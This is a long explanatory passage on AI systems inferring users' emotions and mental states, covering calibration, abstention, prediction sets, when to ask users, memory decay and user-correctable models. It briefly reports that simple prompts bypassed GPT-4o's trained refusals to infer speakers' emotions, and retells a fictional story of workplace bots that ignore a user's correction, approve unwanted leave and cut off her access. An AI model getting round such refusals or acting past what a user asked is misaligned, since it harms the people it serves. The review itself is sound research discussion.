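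People can come away from a chatbot session feeling that they have learned something about themselves. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup, while a control group only answered surveys in an app. Afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of the control group. Among those who responded a week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%.

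The feeling of insight doesn't show that the insights were correct, though they may have been. A mistaken explanation of why a relationship ended could be as striking and comforting as a correct one. Researchers could test this by comparing the chatbot with one that offers equally plausible explanations written for somebody else's breakup. If users reported as many insights from both, the feeling would not depend on the explanation being right.

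### When agreement stops being evidence

Someone who has accepted a system's account of their mental state will tend to confirm it when asked, as in the earlier case of Kate and her therapist. *Mental AI* calls this *post-deployment criterion endogeneity*. The *criterion* is whatever evaluators check an inference against, such as answers to a questionnaire, and it is endogenous when the system has helped to produce it.

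An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a chatbot labels 200 of its users as anxious. The developers let it tell only a random half of them about the label. A month later, they ask all 200 users whether they have been anxious.

| Out of every 100 users labelled anxious | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Were anxious before the label | 40 | 40 |
| Became anxious because of the label | 0 | 10 |
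| Are tired, but now call it anxiety | 0 | 20 |
| Report anxiety a month later | 40 | 70 |

Developers who looked only at the users they had told would conclude that the label was right 70% of the time. It was right 40% of the time. If *p* is the share of labelled users who were anxious to begin with, and *u* is the share of the others who come to report anxiety after hearing the label, then

apparent accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

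Here *p* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.5, which gives 0.7. With the same *u*, a system that was never right would still appear right half the time. If the developers then trained the next version on these reports, it would learn to treat tired people's writing as a sign of anxiety.

Withholding the label from a randomly chosen half of people reveals the 30 extra reports of anxiety, but not that ten of those people became anxious while twenty only changed the word they used. *Mental AI* therefore recommends measuring four outcomes separately: the person's state, how they interpret it, what they say and do, and how other people or institutions treat them. A label can change any one of these without changing the others. Someone might start calling their tiredness anxiety while feeling exactly as before, or lose an opportunity because of a label they reject.

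Some criteria are less exposed to the problem than others. The preprint contrasts reports of anxiety, which depend on how people interpret themselves, with measures such as body temperature or task completion. These measures can still change after a system intervenes, but their meaning doesn't depend on the person accepting the system's label. A clinician's rating falls somewhere in between, especially if the clinician has seen the system's score.

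What people believe about themselves may affect their performance even on a test that looks objective. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback*, Phillips, Jones and colleagues (1999) gave people false feedback about their pulse before testing how well they could detect their heartbeats. People performed worse on a heartbeat-counting task after slow feedback than after fast feedback or none, but slow feedback had no effect on a different heartbeat-detection task. The researchers concluded that expectations and beliefs influence the counting task, so it may not be a good measure of bodily awareness alone.

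A change in what users report is not necessarily harmful, since therapy is supposed to change how people feel and often how they describe themselves. According to the preprint, developers should report such a benefit separately from the accuracy of the underlying inference. A chatbot that mistakes a user's tiredness for anxiety might still help them, for example because it would recommend rest in either case.

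*Mental AI* contains no new data, and its prediction that agreement rises after people hear an inference has yet to be tested across different settings, but there is evidence for parts of the process. In the skin-conductance experiment, labels influenced what people reported feeling. In experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, which the preprint cites, interacting with biased AI changed people's later perceptual, emotional and social judgments, and people could underestimate the AI's influence.

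### When users notice the mistake

Much of the evidence on how people react to readings they think are wrong comes from interviews and field studies, which are better at showing what can happen than how often it does. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) looked at people whose smartwatches contradicted how they felt. Users who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but a worse reading sometimes still worried them. Some felt better after a more positive reading, but a few felt that it invalidated their negative emotions. In an earlier study that the paper cites, confusing stress readings led to mistrust, and some people stopped using the device.

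Users therefore do not always simply accept or reject a reading. A person can think the watch is probably wrong and still worry that it has detected something. That worry is reasonable if the watch is sometimes right, but it means that an error can do harm even when the user spots it.

Positive misreadings can also offend. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system rewrote participants' accounts of their experiences in the first person, so its interpretation read like their own words. Some participants thought of the system as another self, but this became a problem when its positive rewrites contradicted what they felt. One said such encouragement might be easier to take from another person, who wouldn't seem to act as if they knew everything the participant was going through. The remark suggests that the system's apparent certainty bothered this participant as much as its optimism.

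A system can also identify the emotion correctly but misjudge what the user wants. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described a chatbot that acknowledged their irritation without dealing with the problem that had caused it. The participant wanted a solution and said the reply felt manipulative. A better emotion classifier would not have helped, because the chatbot's mistake was to respond to the feeling instead of the problem.

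The same study linked feeling understood with telling a chatbot more. Some people shared sensitive details of grief and trauma. One had talked to a chatbot about their father's death and felt understood partly because it recalled earlier conversations. Other users protected themselves by sharing less, which often limited what they could do with the chatbot. If sounding understanding is enough to encourage disclosure, a chatbot that presents guesses confidently could draw out more private information than one that expresses uncertainty. These interviews can't establish that, because people who want to disclose more may also be more inclined to feel understood.

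Wrong guesses about people's intentions may bother them less when little depends on the guess. In *A Study of Comfortability between Interactive AI and Human* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), 13 people mimed using a tool, such as a marker or scissors, while an AI system or a hidden person guessed which tool they meant. The AI was right 64% of the time and the person 89%. Participants still rated their comfort at 4.2 out of 5 on average. But most of them worked in robotics or a related field, and a wrong guess about a tool matters little, so the result can't be extended to a system that misreads grief.

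Continued use is also a poor sign that a chatbot understands people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes laboratory studies in which researchers assigned people to have an emotional conversation with an AI or a human. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% later chose AI for another conversation, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The studies didn't test what happens after a misreading, but they suggest one reason users might tolerate some mistakes. People who preferred to share their emotions with AI thought it no better than humans at giving support, but much less judgmental. Someone who returns because they feel less judged may do so even if the chatbot often gets their feelings wrong.

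A more informative experiment would have the same chatbot describe some users' feelings accurately and others' inaccurately, with equal warmth, and then measure how much users trusted it, how much they disclosed and whether they came back. Researchers would also need to ask users whether they had noticed the mistake, since those who accept a wrong account might trust the chatbot more than before.

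### Hiring and work

An inference about someone can affect them even if they reject it or never hear of it. If a system scores a job applicant as poorly motivated, the applicant may not get an interview. Their own view of their motivation makes no difference unless the employer asks for it.

*Mental AI* summarises research on automated hiring, including systems that infer personality from recorded video interviews. These systems have had mixed results, and they performed substantially better when researchers trained them on interviewers' judgments than on applicants' own reports. The emotion classifiers described earlier had a similar weakness, matching observers better than the people they classified.

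In an experiment, applicants who expected an algorithm to evaluate their interview gave shorter answers than those who expected a person. They also engaged in less deceptive self-promotion and felt they had fewer chances to show what they could do. Less deception is a benefit if it makes answers more honest, but shorter answers give the system less evidence, and it might wrongly classify them as unenthusiastic.

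In research interviews, job-seekers who had been through hiring that used emotion recognition described the process and its outcomes as unfair. They wanted transparency, privacy and a way to contest the results. Their accounts show that applicants care about how an employer reaches a decision as well as whether they get the job, but these are perceptions and don't show how often the systems made mistakes.

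Employees under continuous monitoring would have a stronger reason to adapt their behaviour than applicants in a single interview. Suppose a system treats scowling as anger, and a worker scowls when she concentrates. She can protect herself by keeping her face neutral, but this takes effort and may distract her from her job. If her scores then improved, her employer might conclude that she had become happier or that the monitoring had helped, even if her feelings about the work were unchanged or the monitoring had made them worse. This prediction is based on incentives, and the hiring experiment supports it only indirectly.

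*Mental AI* makes a broader prediction, which it calls *expressive compression*. If systems recognise only a few emotions, people who repeatedly interact with those systems may come to describe themselves in fewer and simpler terms. The preprint cites an experiment in which access to AI-generated ideas increased some measures of individual writers' creativity but made their stories more alike. That makes the prediction plausible, but the experiment didn't involve labelling anyone's emotions.

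If compression did occur, it could make a system look more accurate. The preprint describes an analysis of 351,734 accounts of relationships in which the amount of detail was only weakly related to the emotion expressed. Some people wrote long, muted accounts, and others wrote short ones with strong feeling. A system that associates strong feelings with long explanations would misread both groups. If these people learned to write in a way that fit this pattern, the system's labels would match their words more closely, but the words might describe their feelings less well.

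The preprint lists compression and lasting changes in people's mental states among the effects that researchers have yet to test properly. But it describes the evidence as strong that people rely on automated systems, that conversation with AI can influence them, and that assessment can change the behaviour it measures.

### Whether better inferences help users

Correct information about one's own state can be useful, especially to people who have difficulty noticing it. In *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, a pilot randomised trial, autistic children used a device that detected bodily signs of anxiety and alerted them. During stressful tasks in the laboratory, children with the device were more likely to start using calming strategies, and their heart rates rose less than the control group's. The device did not significantly change their breathing on the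 measure the researchers used. The benefit probably came from both the alert and the strategies, since an alert alone does not give a frightened child a way to calm down.

An experiment in the review by Sun and colleagues tests more fairly whether accuracy matters. In it, 54 students with a marked fear of enclosed spaces spent six five-minute periods in a small chamber. Some heard tones that followed their real heart rate, some heard a steady 90 tones a minute, and some heard none. After the treatment, the students who had heard their real heart rate were less afraid than those in both other groups, so hearing a tone was evidently not enough to produce the benefit.

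But accurate feedback doesn't always soothe people. In Costa's study, students who felt their true pulse before an audience were more anxious than those who felt a false slow one. Whether it helps to tell people what they feel depends partly on what they can do about it. Knowing that their pulse is racing may help someone who is learning to manage a fear, but may be unwelcome to someone about to speak.

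For chatbots, one might expect that a model with better theory of mind would be more pleasant and useful to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this with two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four techniques that researchers had developed to improve models' answers to questions about characters in stories:

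- *foresee and reflect*, a prompt that has the model predict how a situation might develop before it answers;
- *perspective-taking*, a prompt that has it consider what the other person knows;
- *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it on examples of good answers;
- *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for correct answers and which the researchers could apply only to Llama.

The techniques did improve both models' scores on story tests. Gong and colleagues then adapted them to conversation and tested the models in simulated exchanges with users. On mathematics, physics and moral questions, the original GPT-4o answered correctly 83.2% of the time, and the modified versions between 82.6% and 83.4%. Llama's score fell from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%. None of the techniques significantly improved performance in these subjects, in writing code or in editing documents.

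The results were better in simulated counselling and emotional support. With the perspective-taking prompt, GPT-4o's empathy score on one set of conversations rose from 6.52 to 6.91, and its overall score rose from 7.37 to 7.58. Llama's overall score also rose slightly with that prompt. But using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach Llama, a small model, to infer mental states significantly lowered its scores for ethical conduct, by up to 0.40 points.

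The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the models. Each person chose a topic that mattered to them, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked replies from every version of one model without knowing which version wrote which reply, and the conversation continued from their favourite. The table shows how often people ranked each version first.

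| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Foresee and reflect | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Perspective-taking | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 11.3% |
| Expected if people chose at random | 25% | 20% |

Participants ranked both prompts first more often than the original models, but the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Gong and colleagues also measured agreement among participants with *Kendall's W*, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. Participants showed no clear preference for the versions with higher empathy scores, perhaps because they couldn't tell the versions apart, or because they noticed differences but wanted different things.

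The study doesn't show that accurate inferences are worthless to users. The improvements were small, the models are well behind current ones, and nobody checked whether a reply described the participant's feelings correctly. A technique could make a model infer more without making it right more often, and neither an empathy score nor a ranking would show whether that had happened.

One of the paper's examples suggests that this could happen. A user writes, "I took photos at an art gallery." The original model invites the user to ask any questions they have, while the modified versions speculate about what the user might want to know. Gong and colleagues treat this as progress from a passive text processor to a proactive listener, and it may be if the user had a question in mind. But the user's sentence gives little evidence of any particular wish, and a model that responds to a guessed wish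 has started to over-attribute.

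## Keeping the inference uncertain: calibration, abstention and asking

A guess about someone's state of mind may do little harm if the system tracks how uncertain the guess is. Developers can correct the confidence the system assigns to a guess, have it withhold the guess, or have it ask the user instead. Withholding and asking both depend on the first measure, because the system needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty to decide when to do either.

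### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Evaluators sort the system's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

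*n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a system labels 100 messages. It is 0.9 confident about 60 of them and gets 42 right, and 0.6 confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right. The gap is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is 60/100 × 0.2, or 0.12.

A low ECE doesn't make a system useful. If 5% of users are anxious, a system that gives every user a 5% chance of being anxious is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which users are anxious.

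ECE also requires a right answer for every case, and for emotions evaluators often use the majority vote of observers. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how this can mislead in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Suppose that for every test message, seven out of ten observers say the writer is sad and three say tired, so the majority label is always "sad". A system that always answers "sad" with 95% confidence gets an ECE of 0.05, while one that always answers "sad" with 70% confidence gets 0.30, so the majority vote makes the overconfident system look better. If the evaluators instead check each answer against one randomly chosen observer, the first system's ECE is 0.25 and the second's is zero.

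Tao and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data in which one group of cases had labels split 70 to 30. They applied *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities. Fitting *T* to the majority labels gave 0.62, and any value below 1 makes the classifier more confident. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against randomly drawn labels, so a developer who checked only the first measure would have thought the system had improved.

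Even the better measure compares the system with observers rather than with the writers themselves. If the writers in the earlier example were all tired, the system that matched the observers' 70–30 split would have an ECE of 0.70 against the writers' own accounts. Statistical correction can't reveal this error unless someone has asked the writers.

Some benchmarks also leave out the cases where uncertainty matters most. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer the beliefs, emotions and other mental states of people in real counselling and persuasion dialogues. Human reviewers checked that each multiple-choice question had a single correct answer, and the researchers removed questions on which the reviewers disagreed. They kept 83% of the questions about what a speaker thought or felt, and 54% of those about what would happen next. Most models answered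 at least 80% of the remaining questions about thoughts and feelings correctly. Removing disputed questions is a sensible way to get clean scores, but those scores can't show whether a model recognises an ambiguous case.

### Learning from split votes

Developers can also train a classifier on the full spread of observers' labels. In ordinary training, they adjust the classifier to reduce a loss, usually

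loss = −Σ π_k × log *q*_k

where π_k is the target share for emotion *k* and *q*_k is the probability the classifier gives it. If the target is simply "sad", the loss keeps falling as the probability of sadness approaches 1. If the target is 0.7 sad and 0.3 tired, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives exactly those probabilities. This is why the speech classifiers that Giordano and colleagues trained on listeners' full votes had more realistic confidence.

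Tao and colleagues applied the same idea without retraining, by fitting the correction to all the observers' votes. Their best version reduced ECE, measured against randomly drawn labels, by 55–87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Fitting temperature scaling to one randomly chosen observer's label per example worked as well as fitting it to all the votes. Developers may therefore not need to pay many people to label each message, as long as they don't discard the minority votes. The tests used photographs, sentence pairs and skin images, with simulated disagreement about the skin images, and none involved emotions.

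Chatbots don't normally output a probability for each emotion, but researchers can estimate one by asking the same question repeatedly. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four models to label each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. They compared the spread of answers with labels from three to five people per comment, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They also tested whether the models' answers varied more on comments that people disagreed about. They measured this variation with *entropy*, which is 0 when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out.

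| Model | Gap from people's labels | Gap after best correction | Correlation with people's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on this collection | 0.30 | – | 0.47 |

The correlations for the four chatbots are weak, so a chatbot giving the same answer 40 times is poor evidence that people would agree on the emotion. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, did better after training on labels from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. Most of its improvement was on comments that people agreed about, so training didn't solve the ambiguous cases either.

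Three of the chatbots chose "disapproval" too often and "neutral" too rarely, while Qwen chose "neutral" too often. Correcting each emotion's average rate helped GPT and Llama but made Qwen worse, so a correction that helps one model may not help another. These are small models. The researchers also deliberately included extra comments that people disagreed on, so the gaps would probably be smaller on a typical sample.

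### Declining to label

A system can also withhold a label when its confidence is low, which researchers call *selective prediction*. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best confidence threshold for a given penalty for abstaining. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system answers, and *risk* is its average loss on those cases. If every mistake counts equally, risk is the error rate (*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, 2026).

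Suppose a calibrated system reads 1,000 messages. Its confidence is 0.95 for 200 of them, 0.8 for 300, 0.6 for 300 and 0.4 for 200.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 310 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 190 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 70 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 10 | 5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. This measure depends on whether the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, not on whether its confidence values are accurate. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at 31% however often the system abstained. The video paper also cites a finding that systems can be poorly calibrated on the answers they give, so abstention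 doesn't replace calibration.

A classifier abstains by returning no label, and a chatbot can abstain by answering the question without mentioning feelings. If GPT-5.2 had done this with the question about San Francisco, the user would have received the explanation without "you're not broken" and lost nothing useful. Users therefore often lose much less when a chatbot declines to infer a mental state than when it refuses a request.

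OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for what the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) calls *ungrounded inference*, which means concluding something about a speaker that the audio alone couldn't establish. The card's examples include intelligence, personality and religious beliefs, but not emotions. OpenAI also trained the model to give hedged answers about traits that a voice might reveal, such as an accent. Across both kinds of request, the share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version to 84% in the released one.

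*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that simple prompts could bypass GPT-4o's refusals and make it infer a speaker's emotional state, among other things, with some accuracy. Training had changed the model's responses more than its ability to make such inferences.

OpenAI's system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (2025) used a broader definition of ungrounded inference. It covered any inference that the user's text or image didn't justify, such as naming the job of a woman in a photograph. In OpenAI's tests, o3 scored 0.99 and o4-mini 0.95 on ordinary questions, and 0.92 and 0.81 on questions designed to defeat the training. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for a newer family of voice models, has no score for ungrounded inference. It reports that testers tried to make the models identify sensitive traits, and it gives scores for handling conversations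 about mental health and emotional reliance.

These tests measure whether a model refuses when asked for an inference, but not how often it volunteers one, as GPT-5.2 did. Refusal also differs from selective prediction because it depends on the kind of question rather than the evidence in each case. A model that refused every question about emotion would fail a user who wrote "I'm furious" and then asked for help describing their mood.

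### Keeping several states open

A system can output a *prediction set*, a list of every mental state it hasn't ruled out, instead of a single label or none. *Conformal prediction* builds these sets to contain the right label a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

The developers first run the system on examples whose labels they know. They score each example as 1 minus the probability the system assigned to the correct label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they take the 90th-lowest score as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the system then includes every state to which it gives a probability of at least 0.2.

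With that cutoff, the medication robot would keep all three explanations after one hesitation, since their probabilities were 0.22, 0.38 and 0.41. If it counted that hesitation five times, only avoidance would remain. A prediction set protects against double counting only if the robot made the same mistake on the calibration examples, because the cutoff would then allow for it.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration examples and the right state is on the list. The 90% is also an average over all users. If one group makes up a tenth of users, a system could include the right label for only 54% of that group and still meet the target by including it for 94% of everyone else.

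Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, tried the method on acted speech with six emotion labels, including neutral. To include the right label 90% of the time, their systems had to list about 4 to 4.6 labels on average. When the researchers let the sets miss the right label half the time, the sets shrank to between one and two labels. On a second collection with four labels, at least two of the five systems listed all four every time when the target was 90%.

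Those large sets accurately reflect how uncertain the systems' predictions were. Each system alone chose the right label for only 32–43% of recordings in the first collection, so more accurate systems would give smaller sets. When Yu, Long and Tang calibrated on one collection and tested on the other, the standard method missed its target. A modified version met the target but did not limit the size of the sets. A product calibrated on actors could likewise miss its target when used with customers.

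A large set of possible emotions can also prompt a system to gather more evidence. *EmoRouter* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the words of an utterance, adds the sound if the set contains more than one emotion, and adds video if it still does. In a pilot test, though, a model using words, sound and video scored slightly lower than the same model using words alone (59.0 against 60.3). For 28% of utterances, the model chose the wrong label at every stage.

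The method matched or beat full use of video while taking far less time, but its designers built it for speed rather than caution. If no emotion is probable enough to enter the set, it outputs the most probable one. After the video stage, it also outputs one emotion, however uncertain it still is. In both cases, a system designed to avoid over-attribution could give no label or ask the person. The guarantee also no longer holds, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the calibration examples themselves.

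### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability that a system's best guess is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *A* the cost of asking. If the system acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the cost is *A*. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *A*

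Rearranged, this means the system should act without asking only when *p* is above 1 − *A*/*W*. If the loss is 10 for a wrong act and 1 for a question, the threshold is 0.9. Acting on a guess with a probability of 0.68 then has an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 1 for asking, so the system should ask. If the loss for a wrong act is only 2, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the system can act on the same guess.

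The rule works only if *p* is calibrated. A system that reports 0.95 for guesses that are right 68% of the time will skip the question, with an average loss of 3.2 instead of 1. Overconfidence does the most damage here because the system doesn't ask the question that would have exposed its mistake.

Answers can also be wrong, since people say "I'm fine" when they aren't. If the answer is right with probability *r*, the expected loss from asking is *A* + (1 − *r*) × *W*, and the threshold falls to *r* − *A*/*W*. With the same *A* and *W*, if answers are right 90% of the time, the system should ask when its guess has a probability below 0.8 of being right. If answers are right only 75% of the time, the threshold is 0.65, and a system whose guess has a 0.68 probability of being right should no longer ask.

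Acting on the guess may still be unwise, because its expected loss is 3.2. A response that suits every likely state may be better than either option. For example, a tutor can offer a hint whether a student is bored or confused, and a chatbot can answer the question it was asked.

The wording of a question also affects how much it burdens the user. Gena's robot asks whether she has taken her medication, which she can answer without defending her motives. Asking "Are you avoiding your pills?" would get similar information but would also reveal the robot's guess about her motives. When a mental state matters only because of an underlying fact, asking about that fact is usually safer.

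### What questions do to users

Eric Horvitz listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the faults of early software assistants in 1999, in a passage quoted by *HumanAgencyBench* (2025). The benchmark gives models simulated requests that lack crucial information and scores whether they ask for it. A model loses 4 points out of 10 if its questions don't address the most important missing information. This discourages random questions, but every request in this part of the test needs a question, so the scoring doesn't penalise a model that asks good questions too often.

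Frequent questions can annoy people, and each new one is probably more annoying than the last. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies assistants with a limited budget for interruptions. By the reasoning above, such an assistant should ask where (1 − *p*) × *W* − *A* is largest, which isn't always where it is least certain. If *A* is 1, a question is more worthwhile when *p* is 0.68 and *W* is 10 than when *p* is 0.4 and *W* is 2, because the expected benefit is 2.2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

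The study used simulated users, and two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations for how burdensome they were. This is a reasonable way to compare designs cheaply. But the annotators were inferring a mental state, annoyance, from transcripts, so the study can't show how people would feel if they were interrupted during their own work.

Questions can also make users trust an answer too much. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions could make people feel better understood and more willing to accept a recommendation, even if it had unresolved problems. The risk was greatest in the smaller decisions that the questions raised. A chatbot that asks "Is it work that's getting you down?" may get a correct answer, then give advice based on other assumptions that the user is now less likely to check.

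Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether asking works. A better test would compare the system's inferences with users' own accounts before and after it asks a question, and record whether users notice the remaining mistakes. Asking is still better than guessing when a mistake would be serious, but each answer supports only the inference it addresses.

### Tentative wording

A chatbot can express a guess about a user's feelings as an assertion ("You're feeling abandoned"), a possibility ("You might be feeling abandoned") or a question. The tentative versions are easier to reject and more accurate when the evidence is weak. But "you might be feeling abandoned" still introduces an idea that the user may never have had, and if nothing in the conversation points to abandonment, the guess is unsupported even with "might" in it.

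Tentative wording is also informative only if it varies with the evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to say that a speaker "sounds like" they have a British accent. That phrase came from a rule about a type of question, so the model could use it whether the accent was unmistakable or doubtful. The system card's score counts safe, hedged answers but doesn't measure whether the hedging reflected how likely the model was to be right.

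Researchers can test this in the same way as numerical calibration, with phrases in place of probabilities. They would collect a model's statements about what users feel, group them by whether they use "might", "probably" or "clearly", and ask the users which were true. If the "might" statements were right 62% of the time and the "clearly" statements 64%, users would learn almost nothing from the wording. If the figures were 40% and 90%, users could rely on it.

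Two studies give some reason to expect that models' expressed confidence about users' feelings is poorly calibrated. In the experiment by Fong and colleagues, models moved from "possible" to "likely" when users changed the request, although the evidence stayed the same. On the comments that Inoshita and colleagues tested, models' consistency only weakly matched how much people agreed. Neither study tested whether tentative statements about users' own feelings were less often true than confident ones.

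A developer could have software choose the chatbot's wording based on a calibrated probability that the user is in a given mental state. The chatbot might say nothing about the state below 0.5, ask about it between 0.5 and 0.9, and assert it only above 0.9. The probability is hard to get, since for most chatbots this means querying the model repeatedly or training a separate estimator.

### Conservative updating

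Systems that remember users also need rules for how quickly an inference should form and how long it should last. Gena recommends conservative updating but doesn't specify how to do it. One option is *decay*, which moves an old inference back towards its prior:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀ + (*p* − *p*₀) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *p*₀ is the prior, *p* is the probability when the system made the inference, *t* is the time since then, and *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of one week, the robot's estimate of avoidance after a single hesitation would fall from 0.41 to 0.33 after one week and 0.26 after four, close to the prior of 0.25. The half-life might need to be hours for an irritable mood and years for a political belief. The drone described earlier used a similar drift for β, its confidence in its model of a walker, and performed well. That test lasted seconds and concerned where people walk, so it gives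 little evidence about what half-life would suit a grieving user.

Another option is an *evidence threshold*, which stops a system from storing an inferred mental state until the evidence for it is strong. If the robot had to reach a probability of 0.9 before recording "avoids the topic", it would need seven independent hesitations, which would take seven weeks at one a week. A threshold that high would be dangerous for suicidal intent, because a late inference can lead to a death, so the threshold should depend on what the system will do with the record. The studies of selective prediction test thresholds for single judgments, not for records that build up over months.

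Decay and thresholds can also interfere with each other. If the robot's estimates all move halfway back to their priors each week and the user hesitates once a week, the probability of avoidance levels off below 0.6. It never reaches 0.9, so the robot never records the pattern, even if she really is avoiding the subject. Developers therefore need to test the two rules together, with users who have the mental state as well as users who don't.

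A third measure is to store what the user said separately from what the system inferred. Gena's planned architecture does something similar, with one memory for past interactions and another for current hypotheses about the user. If the robot later learns that the user is hard of hearing, it can recalculate from the recorded pauses, which would be impossible if it had stored only "avoids the topic".

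Keeping the original words also makes it possible to find where a mistake began. In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe how their agent for online students traces a wrong location to the step where it misread "I was born in Seoul". Keeping this evidence reduces privacy, because the system has to store more of what people said and did.

Of the three measures, separate storage has been tested most directly in a chatbot's memory, using the ledger that Chen and colleagues added, although that test concerned permissions, not feelings. Agents took far fewer unauthorised actions with the ledger. Having to check it before acting probably helped as much as the record itself, because models that could see the full conversation had still acted on proposals that had been ignored.

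## Letting users see and correct what has been inferred

Keeping the evidence behind an inference helps a user only if she can see it. Suppose the medication robot has recorded "avoids the topic" and now words its reminders more firmly. The user notices the change but doesn't know that the robot took her pauses for avoidance, so she can't explain that she is hard of hearing. If she snaps at the robot, it may treat her irritation as further evidence of avoidance.

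Noticing a wrong inference also doesn't help users if their objection never reaches the part of the system that acts. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) contains three short stories about workplace assistants that model their users. In one, Kelly asks a human resources bot for help with getting an employee into a programme called First Market Leverage. She shortens the name to FML, and a planning bot responds as if she wanted leave. Kelly writes that she doesn't want to go on leave, but the bot approves it anyway. A security bot then cuts off her computer access and gives her 30 minutes to leave the building.

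Kelly spots the error at once, but she has no single record to correct because each bot builds its own model of her and passes on only part of what she has said. In a happier story from the same set, an assistant turns down a colleague's lunch invitation because its user, Brian, wanted to concentrate. It tells him so that afternoon, when it is too late for him to go. Weisz and colleagues conclude that users may need to know when an assistant learns something about them, and to be able to query and correct its model. The stories show how such failures could happen, but not how likely they are.

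### Student models that students can open

Designers of tutoring software faced this problem decades before chatbots. A tutoring program uses a *learner model*, its estimate of what a student knows and misunderstands, to choose the next exercise. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (2018) credits a researcher named Kay with the idea of *scrutability*, which means that learners can examine the information the system holds about them and, to some extent, how the system arrived at it. Later definitions added the ability to change that information.

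Systems differ in how much say they give students. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) describes models that students can only view, models that student and system negotiate, and models that students can edit freely. In a negotiated system that Mabbott and Bull built in 2006, a student who disagrees with an assessment can propose a different one. The program then shows its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If the student still disagrees, they can answer a few targeted questions to show that their own assessment is right.

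Some evidence suggests that letting users discuss a system's assessments of them helps. In 2008, Kerly and Bull gave 25 children aged 10 and 11 a science program that used smiley faces to show its estimate of what they knew. All the children became better at judging their own knowledge, and those who could also discuss the assessments with a chatbot improved more than those who could only look at them.

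This procedure works better for knowledge of fractions than for feelings, because a short quiz can show whether a student understands fractions but can't settle whether she is lonely. When the system infers a feeling, it can show its evidence and the user can give her own account, but there may be nothing further to test.

### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A program built on explicit rules can display its learner model, but a neural network may have no such record to display. As *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* points out, what the network has inferred about a user is spread across its internal activity. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a way to extract this information and show it beside the chat. The researchers used an open model, Llama 2 Chat, and looked for what it had inferred about the user's age, gender,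 education and socioeconomic status.

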